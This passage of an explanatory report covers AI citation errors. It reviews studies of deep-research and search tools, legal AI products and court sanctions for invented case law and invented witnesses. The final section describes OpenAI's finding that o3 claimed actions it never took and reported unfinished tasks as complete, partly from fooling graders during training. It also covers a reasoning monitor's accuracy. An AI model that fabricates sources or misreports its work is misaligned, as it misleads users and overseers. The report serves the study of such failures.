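Onweller and colleagues also varied how much GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could search. With a limit of two tool calls, the cited pages supported about 79 per cent of GPT-5.4's sentences and about 80 per cent of Opus's. With a limit of 150, support fell to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 58 per cent for Opus. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic at least 92 per cent of the time. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model with many sources confuses what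 each one contains.

The scoring rules may account for part of the fall. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. A longer report with more sentences per citation would score worse, even if the model had meant the citation to cover only the last sentence. The judge also rejected any fact it could not find on the page. If it received only the abstract of the pigeon paper, it would reject the figure of 48 birds even if the full text confirmed it. The percentages are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how many sentences are false.

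Hirsch and colleagues used a stricter measure called citation recall. It is the percentage of sentences needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite. A sentence with no citation counts as a failure. Citation recall was 58.7 per cent for AI-Q, 28.5 per cent for MS-Agent and 7.1 per cent for TrajectoryKit. These systems were the three highest-ranked open-source ones on a popular test of deep research, so a report can score well for quality even when many of its sentences lack a supporting citation.

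The three systems failed in different ways. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the original documents, which means that many of its failures were mislabelled sources. TrajectoryKit often invented a precise statistic and attributed it to a source that did not contain it, much as the model did with the pigeon paper. Another model made these judgements, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 76 per cent of a sample of 50 sentences from AI-Q.

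Giving the final writer text closer to the original seems to help. When Hirsch and colleagues replaced AI-Q's research notes with excerpts from the cited pages, the share of accurate citations rose from 87.6 to 94.1 per cent. On this larger set of 50 questions, recall rose from 64.5 to 69.7 per cent, but that gain is uncertain because both figures have a standard error of about four points.

Amani and colleagues found that, in ordinary chatbot use, the citation directly after a claim supported it in 30 to 46 per cent of cases, depending on the platform or model. Many of the remaining claims had support in other pages the chatbot had cited or retrieved. At least 15 to 20 per cent of all claims had no support in any cited or retrieved page, and those claims received the lowest scores for accuracy.

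### The Tow Center's test of news searches

By March 2025, nearly one in four Americans said they had used AI in place of a traditional search engine, according to *Tow Center's Latest Report on AI Search Engines* (Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar, 2025). The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, at Columbia University, had tested eight AI search tools the month before. The *Columbia Journalism Review* published the results and describes the full method in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

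The researchers copied a passage from each of ten articles from each of 20 news publishers. They gave each passage to every tool and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 requests in all. They chose passages for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results.

The tools answered more than 60 per cent of the requests incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37 per cent for Perplexity to 94 per cent for Grok 3. ChatGPT identified 134 of the 200 articles incorrectly and never declined to answer, although it expressed doubt in 15 replies. Microsoft's Copilot was the only tool that declined more often than it answered.

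Some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, so the researchers expected the tools to decline some requests. Most of the tools guessed instead. The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, gave more correct answers than the free tools from the same companies, but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often.

The test also shows why a working link and a correct source need separate checks. Grok 3 sometimes named the right article but invented its address, and 154 of its 200 citations led to error pages. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 passages. Some tools linked to a copy of the article on Yahoo News or AOL instead of the original publisher's version.

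Each tool received each request only once, and few people use a chatbot to trace a quotation. The tools are also more than a year and a half old. Grok may have improved since then. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, all but seven of the 1,950 links it cited came from its search results. But those users asked different kinds of questions, so the two results are not directly comparable.

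### Commercial legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research tools made some of the strongest claims for retrieval. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters said retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues tested these claims on Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI.

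The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not choose questions on which the tools had failed. Eighty concerned general legal research, including questions from the American bar exam. Seventy depended on a particular court or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false assumption. They graded every answer by hand. A separate grader re-marked 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade 85 per cent of the time.

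An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. An answer was incomplete if the tool declined to help or gave correct information without citing any authority. Only correct, properly cited answers counted as accurate.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
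| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often, but only because Ask Practical Law AI gave so few complete answers. Among complete answers, the rate was about 21 per cent for Lexis+ AI and about 45 per cent for both Thomson Reuters tools. GPT-4, which had no access to legal documents, hallucinated more often overall than any of the three.

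The dispute with the companies is mostly about what "hallucination" means. LexisNexis claims only that its links lead to real legal documents, while Magesh and colleagues also measured whether those documents support the answer. They point out that a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against school segregation, in reply to every question and still meet the company's standard. LexisNexis kept the narrower meaning when it later said that it had promised "not perfection" but that all linked citations would be free of hallucinations.

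According to Magesh and colleagues, Thomson Reuters refused three requests to test its Westlaw tool, so the first published results covered only one of the company's products, Ask Practical Law AI. The company granted access to the Westlaw tool after those results were published.

The study appeared in a journal in 2025, but the researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024. LexisNexis released a second-generation version of its tool soon after they tested the first. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives 17 to 33 per cent as the current hallucination rate for such systems. Magesh and colleagues also made the questions deliberately difficult and did not intend the figures as an estimate for everyday legal work. The figures are good evidence that retrieval had not eliminated hallucination in 2024, but not of how reliable current products are.

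### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

Search can give a model text it lacks, which usually improves its answers. Amani and colleagues took the questions for which each model had chosen to search and asked it the same questions with search turned off. Another model graded the accuracy of the answers on a scale up to 5. With search, the average rose from 2.81 to 3.50 for GPT-5.3-chat, from 2.50 to 3.13 for DeepSeek and from 3.30 to 3.81 for Grok. Claude's average fell slightly, from 3.41 to 3.29. These grades are rough, because in a small check only 67 per cent of the grader's accuracy scores were within one point of the human score.

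Retrieval also makes it easier to cite works that exist. When Liu and colleagues tested medical chatbots, the chatbots very rarely cited nonexistent publications. Xu and colleagues saw no such benefit in computer science, but the search settings in their test may not have worked.

Better search cannot stop a model from misreading the right document. Magesh and colleagues judged that poor retrieval contributed to 47 per cent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers but only 20 per cent of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61 per cent of Westlaw's. In one of these, the retrieved judgment reported that the company behind the online game *Second Life* had announced it would recognise its players' intellectual property. Westlaw's tool presented the announcement as the court's own ruling.

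A model can also read selectively, even when the whole document is in its context. It may report a law from the background section of a judgment and omit that the court struck it down. And it can claim more than the text supports. With the pigeon paper, the search found the right article and the link worked, but the model added figures it had never received.

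## How invented case law reaches courts, and what courts do

Lawyers support their briefs, the written arguments in a case, with citations to earlier decisions. In the United States, England and other common-law countries, those decisions are part of the law, so a lawyer who cites an invented one is relying on invented law. Unlike most scientific papers, a brief also has an opponent with a good reason to look up every citation. Courts have therefore produced some of the most detailed records of how false references get into documents, including lawyers' explanations under oath.

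A legal citation has much the same parts as an academic one. One American brief from 2025 cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, 908 F.3d 49 (D.C. Cir. 2018). The numbers refer to page 49 of volume 908 in the third series of the *Federal Reporter*, and the brackets give the court and year. The citation is correctly formatted, but the case does not exist. Page 49 of that volume is in the middle of a criminal appeal from a different court.

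### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, needed court decisions supporting the opposite view. According to Willison's *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (2023), which draws on the court filings, Schwartz asked ChatGPT for examples and received several invented ones. ChatGPT could not search the web at the time. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it in the federal court in Manhattan.

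Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases, and the court asked for copies. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT, which supplied text for the missing opinions, and the lawyers filed that too. The request for copies should have exposed the problem, but ChatGPT could invent the opinions as it had invented the citations. It also had more to work from this time, because the conversation now contained a name, a court, a year and a point of law for each case.

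Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real. ChatGPT answered that it was, and that the other cases were in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases of American law. A search of either database would have shown otherwise. Xu and colleagues later found that models did worse than guessing when asked to tell real references from false ones, but in early 2023 few lawyers would have known how unreliable ChatGPT's answer was.

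The lawyers told the court that they had been ignorant, not malicious. Techdirt's *The Sanctions Hearing For ChatGPT Using Lawyers… Did Not Go Well* (2023) accepts this but still calls their work "horrifically bad lawyering". Before citing a case, American lawyers routinely check whether later rulings have overturned it, and that check would have revealed that *Varghese* did not exist. The lawyers blamed a billing problem that had cut off their research tool's access to federal cases. The table of legal authorities in their written apology listed *Varghese* and other invented cases alongside the real ones, and they had to file a corrected version.

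Judge Kevin Castel fined them $5,000 in June 2023, as Fortune's *Lawyer fired after ChatGPT use is sticking with AI tools* (2023) reports. He found that they acted in bad faith, largely because they stood by the cases after Avianca and the court questioned them.

### The duty to read a case before citing it

Castel could rely on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, without a new rule about AI. Under Rule 11, a lawyer who submits a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, which does not include invented decisions, or in a serious argument for changing the law.

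In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, said that this requires lawyers, at a minimum, to read the authorities they rely on and so confirm their "existence and validity". The lawyer in that case had cited one nonexistent decision, which ChatGPT had given her. According to Advocate Magazine's *AI in the courts*, the judges referred her to the court's grievance panel and ordered her to give her client a copy of their opinion.

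A breach of the duty does not always lead to punishment. In the Second Circuit, a judge must find "subjective bad faith", which concerns the lawyer's state of mind, before imposing sanctions under Rule 11 on the court's own initiative or under the court's inherent power to control its proceedings. If an opponent formally requests Rule 11 sanctions, unreasonable conduct can be enough, but the lawyer first has 21 days to withdraw the filing. The lawyer gets no such period when the judge acts alone, which is the main reason for the stricter test. Some other federal courts do not require bad faith in that situation.

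A judge can find bad faith where a lawyer lies deliberately, but also where a lawyer claims to know something without knowing it, or realises that a citation is probably false and avoids checking. Earlier warnings count as evidence, so carelessness may explain a first invented citation but is a much less plausible explanation for a second one after a judge's warning.

The High Court in London dealt with two cases together in *Ayinde v Haringey* (June 2025). In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent decisions in a housing claim against a London council. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court held that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but chose not to start them, and it referred both lawyers to their regulators. It also listed the penalties available in future cases, including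 a public reprimand, an order for costs, contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police.

### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

Steven Feldman lost his client's case by filing more false citations after others had pointed out the first ones. In her 33-page opinion in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (February 2026), Judge Katherine Polk Failla describes what happened.

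The toy company Flycatcher had sued a group of sellers in the same Manhattan court for trademark infringement and dealing in stolen goods. Feldman represented one of them, Affable Avenue, and in June 2025 he filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant and wanted the same outcome, found at least 13 cases in the brief that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the words Feldman quoted. The brief also had two introductions with much the same content, which added to MacMull's suspicion that a language model had written it.

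MacMull asked Feldman to withdraw the brief. Feldman instead asked MacMull to check a new draft, then falsely claimed to have told the court about the errors. MacMull reported them himself.

Failla ordered Feldman to explain why she should not punish him. In his reply, he compared lawyers to the scribes in "the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal". To argue that his conduct was less serious, he also quoted a sentence that he attributed to the *Mata* decision, but it came from a law firm's article about *Mata*. In July Failla told him that new technology did not excuse him from verifying the cases he cited. In August he submitted another brief, which contained the citation to *Himmelstein v. Comcast*.

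Feldman had meant to cite *Himmelstein v. Matthew Bender*, a real 2021 New York decision on the point he was arguing, which he had cited correctly earlier in the same lawsuit. The false citation kept one surname but changed the opponent, court, year, volume and page. He tried to defend it with a screenshot of a Google Scholar search, but the screenshot showed another case, involving a Himmelstein and Comcast, with a different volume, page and year. That case concerned credit reporting and did not mention the New York law at issue.

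At a hearing later that month, Feldman testified that he had found cases for the first brief through Google and the legal research service vLex, then put his draft through three rounds of checking by AI programs. He suggested that one of these rounds had introduced the errors, and admitted that he had not checked the citations himself. He said he "didn't have the time" to go to a law library, where he could have used Westlaw and Lexis. When Failla remarked that a quarter of his cases were nonexistent, he corrected the figure to 14 out of 60, or 23 per cent.

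Failla accepted that AI had invented the cases. She did not accept that the checking programs had introduced the errors, because his accounts kept changing. She pointed out that even if his account were true, he had broken Rule 11 by citing cases he had not read.

Before ending a lawsuit as a punishment, courts in the Second Circuit usually weigh five factors: whether the lawyer acted in bad faith, how much the conduct harmed others, whether it formed a pattern, whether the lawyer corrected it, and whether it is likely to happen again. Failla decided all five against Feldman. She struck out Affable's filings and entered a default judgment, so Flycatcher won against Affable without having to prove its claims. She left the amount of damages for later and allowed MacMull to apply for his legal fees.

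The judgment is against Affable, although nothing in Failla's account suggests that the company had any part in the citations. Failla relied on *Link v. Wabash Railroad*, a 1962 Supreme Court decision under which a lawyer's acts bind the client. *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, suggests that Affable's remedy would be a malpractice suit against Feldman. Affable would then have to litigate again, and might not recover its loss.

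Failla considered a lesser penalty but concluded that orders and threats had not stopped the lawyer. She could presumably have removed him from the case instead. That would have kept him from filing more false citations in the case without deciding the dispute against his client, but it would have been a weaker warning to other lawyers.

### The invented witnesses in New Mexico

Stephen Aarons, a criminal defence lawyer in Santa Fe, filed a brief that contained invented testimony, though no invented cases. His client, Oscar Renee Sandoval, had received a life sentence in 2025 for murdering the mother of his children. Appeal judges usually rely on the trial record instead of hearing the witnesses again, so a false account of the testimony can undermine an appeal as badly as a false account of the law.

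In a September 2026 order, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), the New Mexico Supreme Court named four "wholly fabricated witnesses" in the brief: Officer Michelle Amarillo, Officer Sanchez, Manal Al-Jibury and Teresa Marquez. The order distinguishes them from three people to whom the brief attributed false testimony. According to the brief, Danny Stanton described threats from the defendant, Linda Stanton described the threats to her husband, and Mariah Chavez described the gunman's clothes and appearance. The brief also misrepresented two real decisions by the same court.

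Aarons told the justices at a hearing in August that he had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary", according to KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*, a Reuters report. 24tv.ua's *Адвоката покарали за використання фальшивих свідчень від ChatGPT*, a Ukrainian news report based on one by Ars Technica, adds that Aarons said he had used Rev.com to transcribe the court's audio recordings. He then uploaded the transcript to ChatGPT, which was running OpenAI's o3 model, together with court papers, a list of issues for the appeal and some of the evidence. He considered the transcript accurate enough and thought the errors arose after he uploaded it.

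That answers the question of what Aarons uploaded, but not what the model received. ChatGPT Enterprise places at most 110,000 tokens from a single document directly in the context, which is about nine hours of testimony at an ordinary speaking pace. A murder trial can easily last longer than that. Aarons may have used a different version of ChatGPT with a different limit, and no published account of the case shows which parts of the transcript reached the model. If the model received only selected passages, it could have filled the gaps with the testimony one would expect at a murder trial, as models do when they summarise a document from its title. If it received the whole transcript, it invented testimony even though the real testimony was in its context. Errors in the automatic transcript might explain a wrong name, but they are unlikely to explain invented testimony from four witnesses.

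One of the invented names, "Manal Al-Jibury", may have come from real material, as parts of invented references often do. The murdered woman was Shirin Al-Jibury, and relatives of a victim often testify at murder trials.

Aarons stressed at the hearing that he had cited only real cases, even if the brief misdescribed them. Justice C. Shannon Bacon saw no significant difference between inventing a decision and misrepresenting one, since both break a lawyer's duty to be honest with the court. She also rejected his claim that he had not understood how much ChatGPT could invent. According to 24tv.ua, she told him that he had either chosen to stay ignorant or taken a gamble, and that the rules of professional conduct allowed neither. Justice Michael Vigil compared ChatGPT to a junior lawyer, whose draft a senior lawyer must check before signing it.

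The court held Aarons in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to the state's disciplinary board. It also barred him from appearing before it until any disciplinary proceedings end. The court struck out all the briefs in the appeal and appointed a public defender, so Sandoval's appeal starts again. Within weeks of the brief's filing in August 2025, prosecutors had asked the court to remove parts of it, but Sandoval did not get a new lawyer until September 2026.

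The justices were particularly concerned that Aarons had not told Sandoval, who could not decide whether to keep him as a lawyer without knowing what had gone wrong. Aarons had told only the family, and he described that conversation by saying, "I just said there was a problem with a brief that I filed."

### Other routes into a filing

Lawyers who use specialist software can have the same problem. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, removed Steven Howe from a drug trafficking appeal. Howe had used CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool, to prepare two briefs. Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'* reports that the briefs misrepresented cases and included quotations that appear in no legal authority. Magesh and colleagues showed in 2024 that such tools make errors, so using one does not replace reading the cases. Removing Howe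 also protected his client's appeal, which a default judgment could not have done.

A lawyer can also get false citations from another lawyer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucination Stemming from Contract Lawyer's Research* (2025) describes *Dehghani v. Castro*, in which a lawyer named Millan bought a brief from a freelance lawyer through a company called LAWCLERK. He did not read the cases it cited, and the other side could not find many of them. He then filed "corrected" citations, but admitted at a hearing that these were only the real cases he thought closest to the nonexistent ones. The freelancer said, through Millan's staff, that he should have reviewed her work and that she had destroyed her files under company policy. A judge fined Millan $1,500 and ordered him to report himself to the disciplinary boards of two states.

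Judges do not always catch the errors either. In Georgia, a prosecutor submitted a brief containing nonexistent cases, and a trial court relied on the brief in denying a new trial to Hannah Payne, who had been convicted of murder. When Payne appealed, the prosecutor again cited cases that did not support her argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026). The Georgia Supreme Court threw out the trial court's decision, sent the case back and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

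Opposing lawyers usually have an incentive to check each other's citations, but they may not do it. In June 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi disqualified lawyers on both sides of a dispute over legal fees because both sides had filed briefs with AI errors, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*.

### How many cases there are, and who files them

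Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, maintains the most widely used list of court decisions involving invented case law. It had 160 cases according to the title of a July 2025 article. A later version, with entries up to 26 January 2026, had 979.

The database covers courts and tribunals worldwide. It includes a decision if the judge discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Most entries involve false citations, but Charlotin also includes false quotations, misrepresented evidence and other faulty arguments. He also includes some decisions in which the judge did not confirm that anyone had used AI. The database therefore counts decisions about AI errors, only some of which involve fabricated cases.

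The list leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but did not write about. The Volokh Conspiracy calls the published decisions "just the tip of the iceberg", partly because most American decisions come from state trial courts and never appear on Westlaw.

The 50 most recent entries in that version cover just two weeks. Thirty involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers. The other two involved a prosecutor and, in India, a judge. Charlotin named the AI tool in only two of the 50. Eighteen ended at least partly in a warning, while only four included a fine or an order to pay costs. The large penalties in the news therefore seem unusual, although some of the 50 cases were still waiting for a final decision.

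In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025), published by Stanford, Riana Pfefferkorn used Charlotin's list to find out which American lawyers were involved. She looked up the size of each firm in 114 cases from June 2023 to October 2025. Some cases involved more than one firm, for a total of 129.

| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
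| 26 to 100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 7 | 5.4% |
| Government office | 2 | 1.6% |

The lawyer represented the plaintiff in 56 per cent of the cases and the defendant in 31 per cent. The rest were matters such as bankruptcy or probate, which do not fit neatly into either category. Only 34 of the 114 cases named the software. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of these, Westlaw's AI tools in six and Claude in five.

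These figures describe only the lawyers whom courts caught, and they do not show that lawyers in small firms are more careless. Pfefferkorn notes that small and solo practices dominate the American legal profession, so many of the cases would probably involve them anyway. She does not compare their share of the cases with their share of all filings. Large firms may also have staff who catch false citations before filing. ChatGPT may appear most often because more lawyers use it, or because lawyers are more likely to mention it when they explain themselves.

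She had to guess that some lawyers worked alone, for instance when they had no website. She also left out expert witnesses and 160 American cases involving people without a lawyer, which outnumber the cases she studied.

### Whether sanctions deter

Under Rule 11, a sanction must be no more severe than is needed to deter the same lawyer and others in a similar position. Charlotin's count has risen quickly since *Mata*, which makes it tempting to conclude that sanctions do not work. But the count depends on several things besides how careful lawyers are:

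recorded cases = filings written with AI × share containing false material × share that somebody notices × share that a judge writes about.

Suppose that AI use, detection and written decisions each rose by 80 per cent, while the share of AI-assisted filings with false material stayed the same. The number of recorded cases would rise almost sixfold (1.8³ ≈ 5.8), which is close to the actual increase between July 2025 and January 2026. The 80 per cent figure is hypothetical, but all three have probably increased. Opponents now know what to look for, and software can help them find it. In one Kansas case, the judge did not establish whether a brief contained invented material, but Charlotin's checking program found at least two examples in it.

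The count therefore can't show whether lawyers have become more or less careful. A better test would check a random sample of court filings each year, as Xu and colleagues did with the references in conference papers. They knew how many papers they had checked, so they could calculate the share affected, but Charlotin's database has no comparable total.

Individual cases help show why some lawyers are not deterred. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Especially Concerned About Hallucinations in Criminal Defense Lawyer's Filings* (2025) quotes a California decision about a lawyer named Siddell, who had practised for 54 years. He had taken courses on AI and knew that it could invent cases, but he felt rushed and did not check. The court fined him $1,500. Other lawyers in 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* blamed illness, family emergencies, assistants and computer problems.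 Aarons also told the New Mexico court that he had recently taken courses on AI, according to *New Mexico Attorney Disciplined for Improper 'Supervision' of Generative AI Output*, an article by a company that sells such courses. The article does not make clear whether he took them before or after he filed the brief.

Siddell's case suggests that more warnings would not have helped much, because he already had the information. A greater penalty might have changed his priorities. Many of the fines are small compared with what a lawyer can earn by saving days of research. The $10,000 fine that a California appeals court imposed in September 2025 was a record. In 2026, New Mexico fined Aarons $5,000, the same amount Castel had imposed three years earlier. Aarons also faces a disciplinary referral, which could cost far more than the fine.

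Some judges have decided that fines are inadequate. In July 2025 Judge Anna Manasco, in Alabama, removed three lawyers at the large firm Butler Snow from a prisoner's lawsuit because their filings contained false citations from ChatGPT. She reasoned that if fines and public embarrassment worked, there would not be so many similar cases. Her reasoning has the same weakness as the argument from Charlotin's count, since nobody knows how many cases there would have been without the fines.

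The Butler Snow case can also support the more hopeful view that the false citations were an isolated lapse. The lawyers had broken an existing firm policy. Butler Snow hired another firm to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings from cases involving the five lawyers, and, according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*, the reviewers found no other incorrect case references. The review covered only those lawyers' cases in certain federal courts, and Butler Snow paid for it. Still, it is one of the few reviews of filings that did not lead to a complaint.

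Only five lawyers appeared in more than one of the 114 cases that Pfefferkorn examined, so few appear to repeat the mistake after a court catches them. This is weak evidence that sanctions work, because many of the cases were recent and left little time for a second offence. The repeat cases do not clearly show that sanctions fail, either. One family lawyer appeared in four cases within 30 days, so he may have filed some of the later briefs before the first court criticised him. Feldman is a much clearer example of a lawyer who continued despite warnings.

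Sanctions against lawyers have even less influence on people who represent themselves. They have no licence to lose, may never hear about *Mata*, and often cannot pay for the databases that would show a case is false. Judges seem to recognise this. In the two weeks of entries from January 2026, 15 of the 30 cases involving such people included a warning, and only two an order to pay money.

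## Training models to admit that a source is missing

Sanctions affect the people who use a model, but its developer can try to change what the model writes when a source is missing. Most scoring gives a model no credit for admitting that a source is missing. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, on some tasks where this admission was the answer that scored well.

OpenAI describes the method in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on how the company tested its new models and what risks it found. The models include gpt-5-thinking, which, like its predecessor o3, writes out its reasoning before it answers.

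OpenAI calls a reply deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. Summarising a page that never loaded as if the model had read it would count, but an ordinary factual mistake would not. OpenAI says o3 sometimes claimed actions it had not taken, reported unfinished tasks as complete and made up past experiences. The company thinks reinforcement learning can teach this behaviour, because a model earns a high reward when its false claims fool an imperfect grader.

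### Impossible tasks

OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The tasks came from situations in which earlier models had often deceived users. Some required a tool, such as a web browser, that the trainers had disabled or set to return error codes. Some lacked something essential, such as the image the user was asking about. Some were programming jobs that the model could not finish, for example because it had no network access or the job was far too large.

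With the invented pigeon paper, the training would work roughly like this. The model receives the link and a request for a summary, and calls the fetch tool, which returns an error. Over many attempts, the model usually describes 48 birds released near a harbour, but a few times it says that the page did not open. The grader gives the admissions a high score and the invented summaries a low one, so training makes admissions more likely.

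When trainers deliberately break the tool that opens a page, they know that the model did not get its summary from the page, even if the summary is right. The grader therefore doesn't need to know anything about the page's subject. Grading only for correctness, by contrast, can give full marks to a lucky guess from the title.

### Results for o3 and gpt-5-thinking

OpenAI compared the two models on four tests. Lower figures are better in the first three rows of the table, and higher figures are better in the last.

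| Test | What the figure measures | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing with broken tools | Deceptive replies | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about charts, with the charts removed | Deceptive replies | 87% | 9% |
| Programming tasks with an obstacle | Deceptive replies | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench | Recall: share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained | 44% | 53% |

The test with broken tools comes closest to measuring whether a model falsely claims to have read a source. The model has to browse to answer a user's question, but the browser does not work, and a reply is deceptive if it hides this. For the second test, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. A model that answers must either invent what the chart contained or guess from the question.

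The programming test checks whether a model falsely reports its work, such as by claiming to have finished a job that an obstacle had blocked. OpenAI used 11 kinds of obstacle, and gpt-5-thinking was less deceptive than o3 with 10 of them.

Kirichenko and colleagues created AbstentionBench to test whether models abstain when a question is underspecified, badly posed or impossible to answer. OpenAI reports recall, which is

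recall = questions on which the model rightly abstained ÷ all questions on which it should have abstained.

Out of every 100 questions that called for abstention, o3 failed to abstain on 56 and gpt-5-thinking on 47, a reduction of about 16 per cent. The deception rate fell by about 82 per cent when tools were broken, 90 per cent when charts were missing and 64 per cent in programming.

The three large improvements are on tests that closely match the three kinds of training task. AbstentionBench is harder in a different way, because a model often has to work out that a question has no good answer from the question alone, without clues such as an error code or a missing chart. The training included requests with missing information, but OpenAI's example is a missing image, which is much easier to notice than a hidden ambiguity or a false assumption.

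### How much the training explains

OpenAI designed the training, ran the tests and graded its own models. The tests also resemble the training so closely that a model could do well by learning a narrow habit, such as reporting a failure whenever it receives an error code. Good results are still useful because error codes are common in practice, but they are weaker evidence of how a model handles links that lead to a login page or a paywall, where the fetch appears to succeed.

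The comparison does not isolate the effect of the impossible tasks either. OpenAI compares gpt-5-thinking with o3, which differs from it in many ways, and not with a copy of gpt-5-thinking trained without those tasks. The experiment by Ahmed and colleagues with blank and wrong images supports the method more directly, because they compared the same models before and after training. But their trained models still had trouble with wrong images of the right type. A model may likewise learn to report an empty page and still treat an abstract as the full paper.

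The improvement may not extend to every kind of prompt. Asadi and colleagues tested several models, including GPT-5, with missing images and found an average failure rate far above OpenAI's 9 per cent, especially when the prompt contained typical test instructions. The studies used different questions and definitions of failure, and an average over several models does not show GPT-5's own rate. Still, the effect of the added instructions suggests that whether a model mentions a missing image depends heavily on how the user asks.

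There is also little reason to expect training with broken tools to reduce invented references. When someone asks a model without a search tool for ten papers on digital libraries, no tool fails and nothing is missing from the request. In the test by Xu and colleagues, about half of GPT-5's references were invalid, although the prompts gave it little room to admit that it lacked valid ones.

### Checking real conversations

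OpenAI also looked for deception in a large set of conversations representative of real ChatGPT use. A monitor analysed the models' written reasoning and flagged about 4.8 per cent of o3's replies and about 2.1 per cent of those from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking.

On an internal set of labelled conversations, OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81 per cent and its recall at 84 per cent. About 81 of every 100 replies it flagged were deceptive, and it caught about 84 of every 100 deceptive replies. If both figures also held for real conversations, the true rate would be

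true rate = share flagged × precision ÷ recall,

or about 4.6 per cent for o3 and 2.0 per cent for gpt-5-thinking.

The precision figure may not hold, because precision depends on how common deception is in the material. A monitor that wrongly flags one honest reply in a hundred looks precise when half the replies are deceptive, but much less so when only two in a hundred are. OpenAI does not give the mix of its labelled set. A calculation that avoids this problem uses the share of honest replies that the monitor wrongly flags, e:

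true rate = (share flagged − e) ÷ (recall − e).

Suppose e is 1 per cent for both models. The true rates would then be about 4.6 per cent for o3 and 1.3 per cent for gpt-5-thinking, and almost half of the flags on gpt-5-thinking would be false alarms. The true rate would be lower for gpt-5-thinking by a factor of about 3.5, compared with 2.3 in the raw figures. False alarms that affect both models equally therefore can't explain the improvement.

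A more serious limitation for false reading claims is that the monitor looks for deception in the written reasoning. It can easily miss a summary composed from a title if the model never wrote that the page had failed to load. The overall percentage also combines flagged cases that range from serious to fairly minor.

The rate fell in every category that OpenAI measured except one, in which the model decides not to cite sources although its instructions require citations. OpenAI notes that many of these cases had no relevant source to cite. Leaving out the citation is then better than inventing one, though a fully honest reply would also mention that the model had found no source. A model that has learned to invent fewer sources might well leave out required citations more often.

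### Mixed results in later models

Later models did not consistently maintain GPT-5's improvement. Williams and colleagues found that ChatGPT misstated tool results more than three times as often with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-5.2.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published when the model came out in March, gave little warning of this increase. OpenAI had simulated conversations to look for deception and concluded that very significant increases in misbehaviour were unlikely, especially in the most concerning categories. A tripling from such a low rate may not count as "very significant", but it matters to users who rely on the model to report what a tool returned.

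GPT-5.5 followed in April. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that some rates of deception in simulated ChatGPT conversations were higher than for GPT-5.4 and others were lower. The estimated rate of fabricated facts rose. OpenAI suspects that part of this rise is not real, because it removes personal details from conversations before testing, which may affect the two models differently. The grader could presumably mistake the altered names and details for fabrications.

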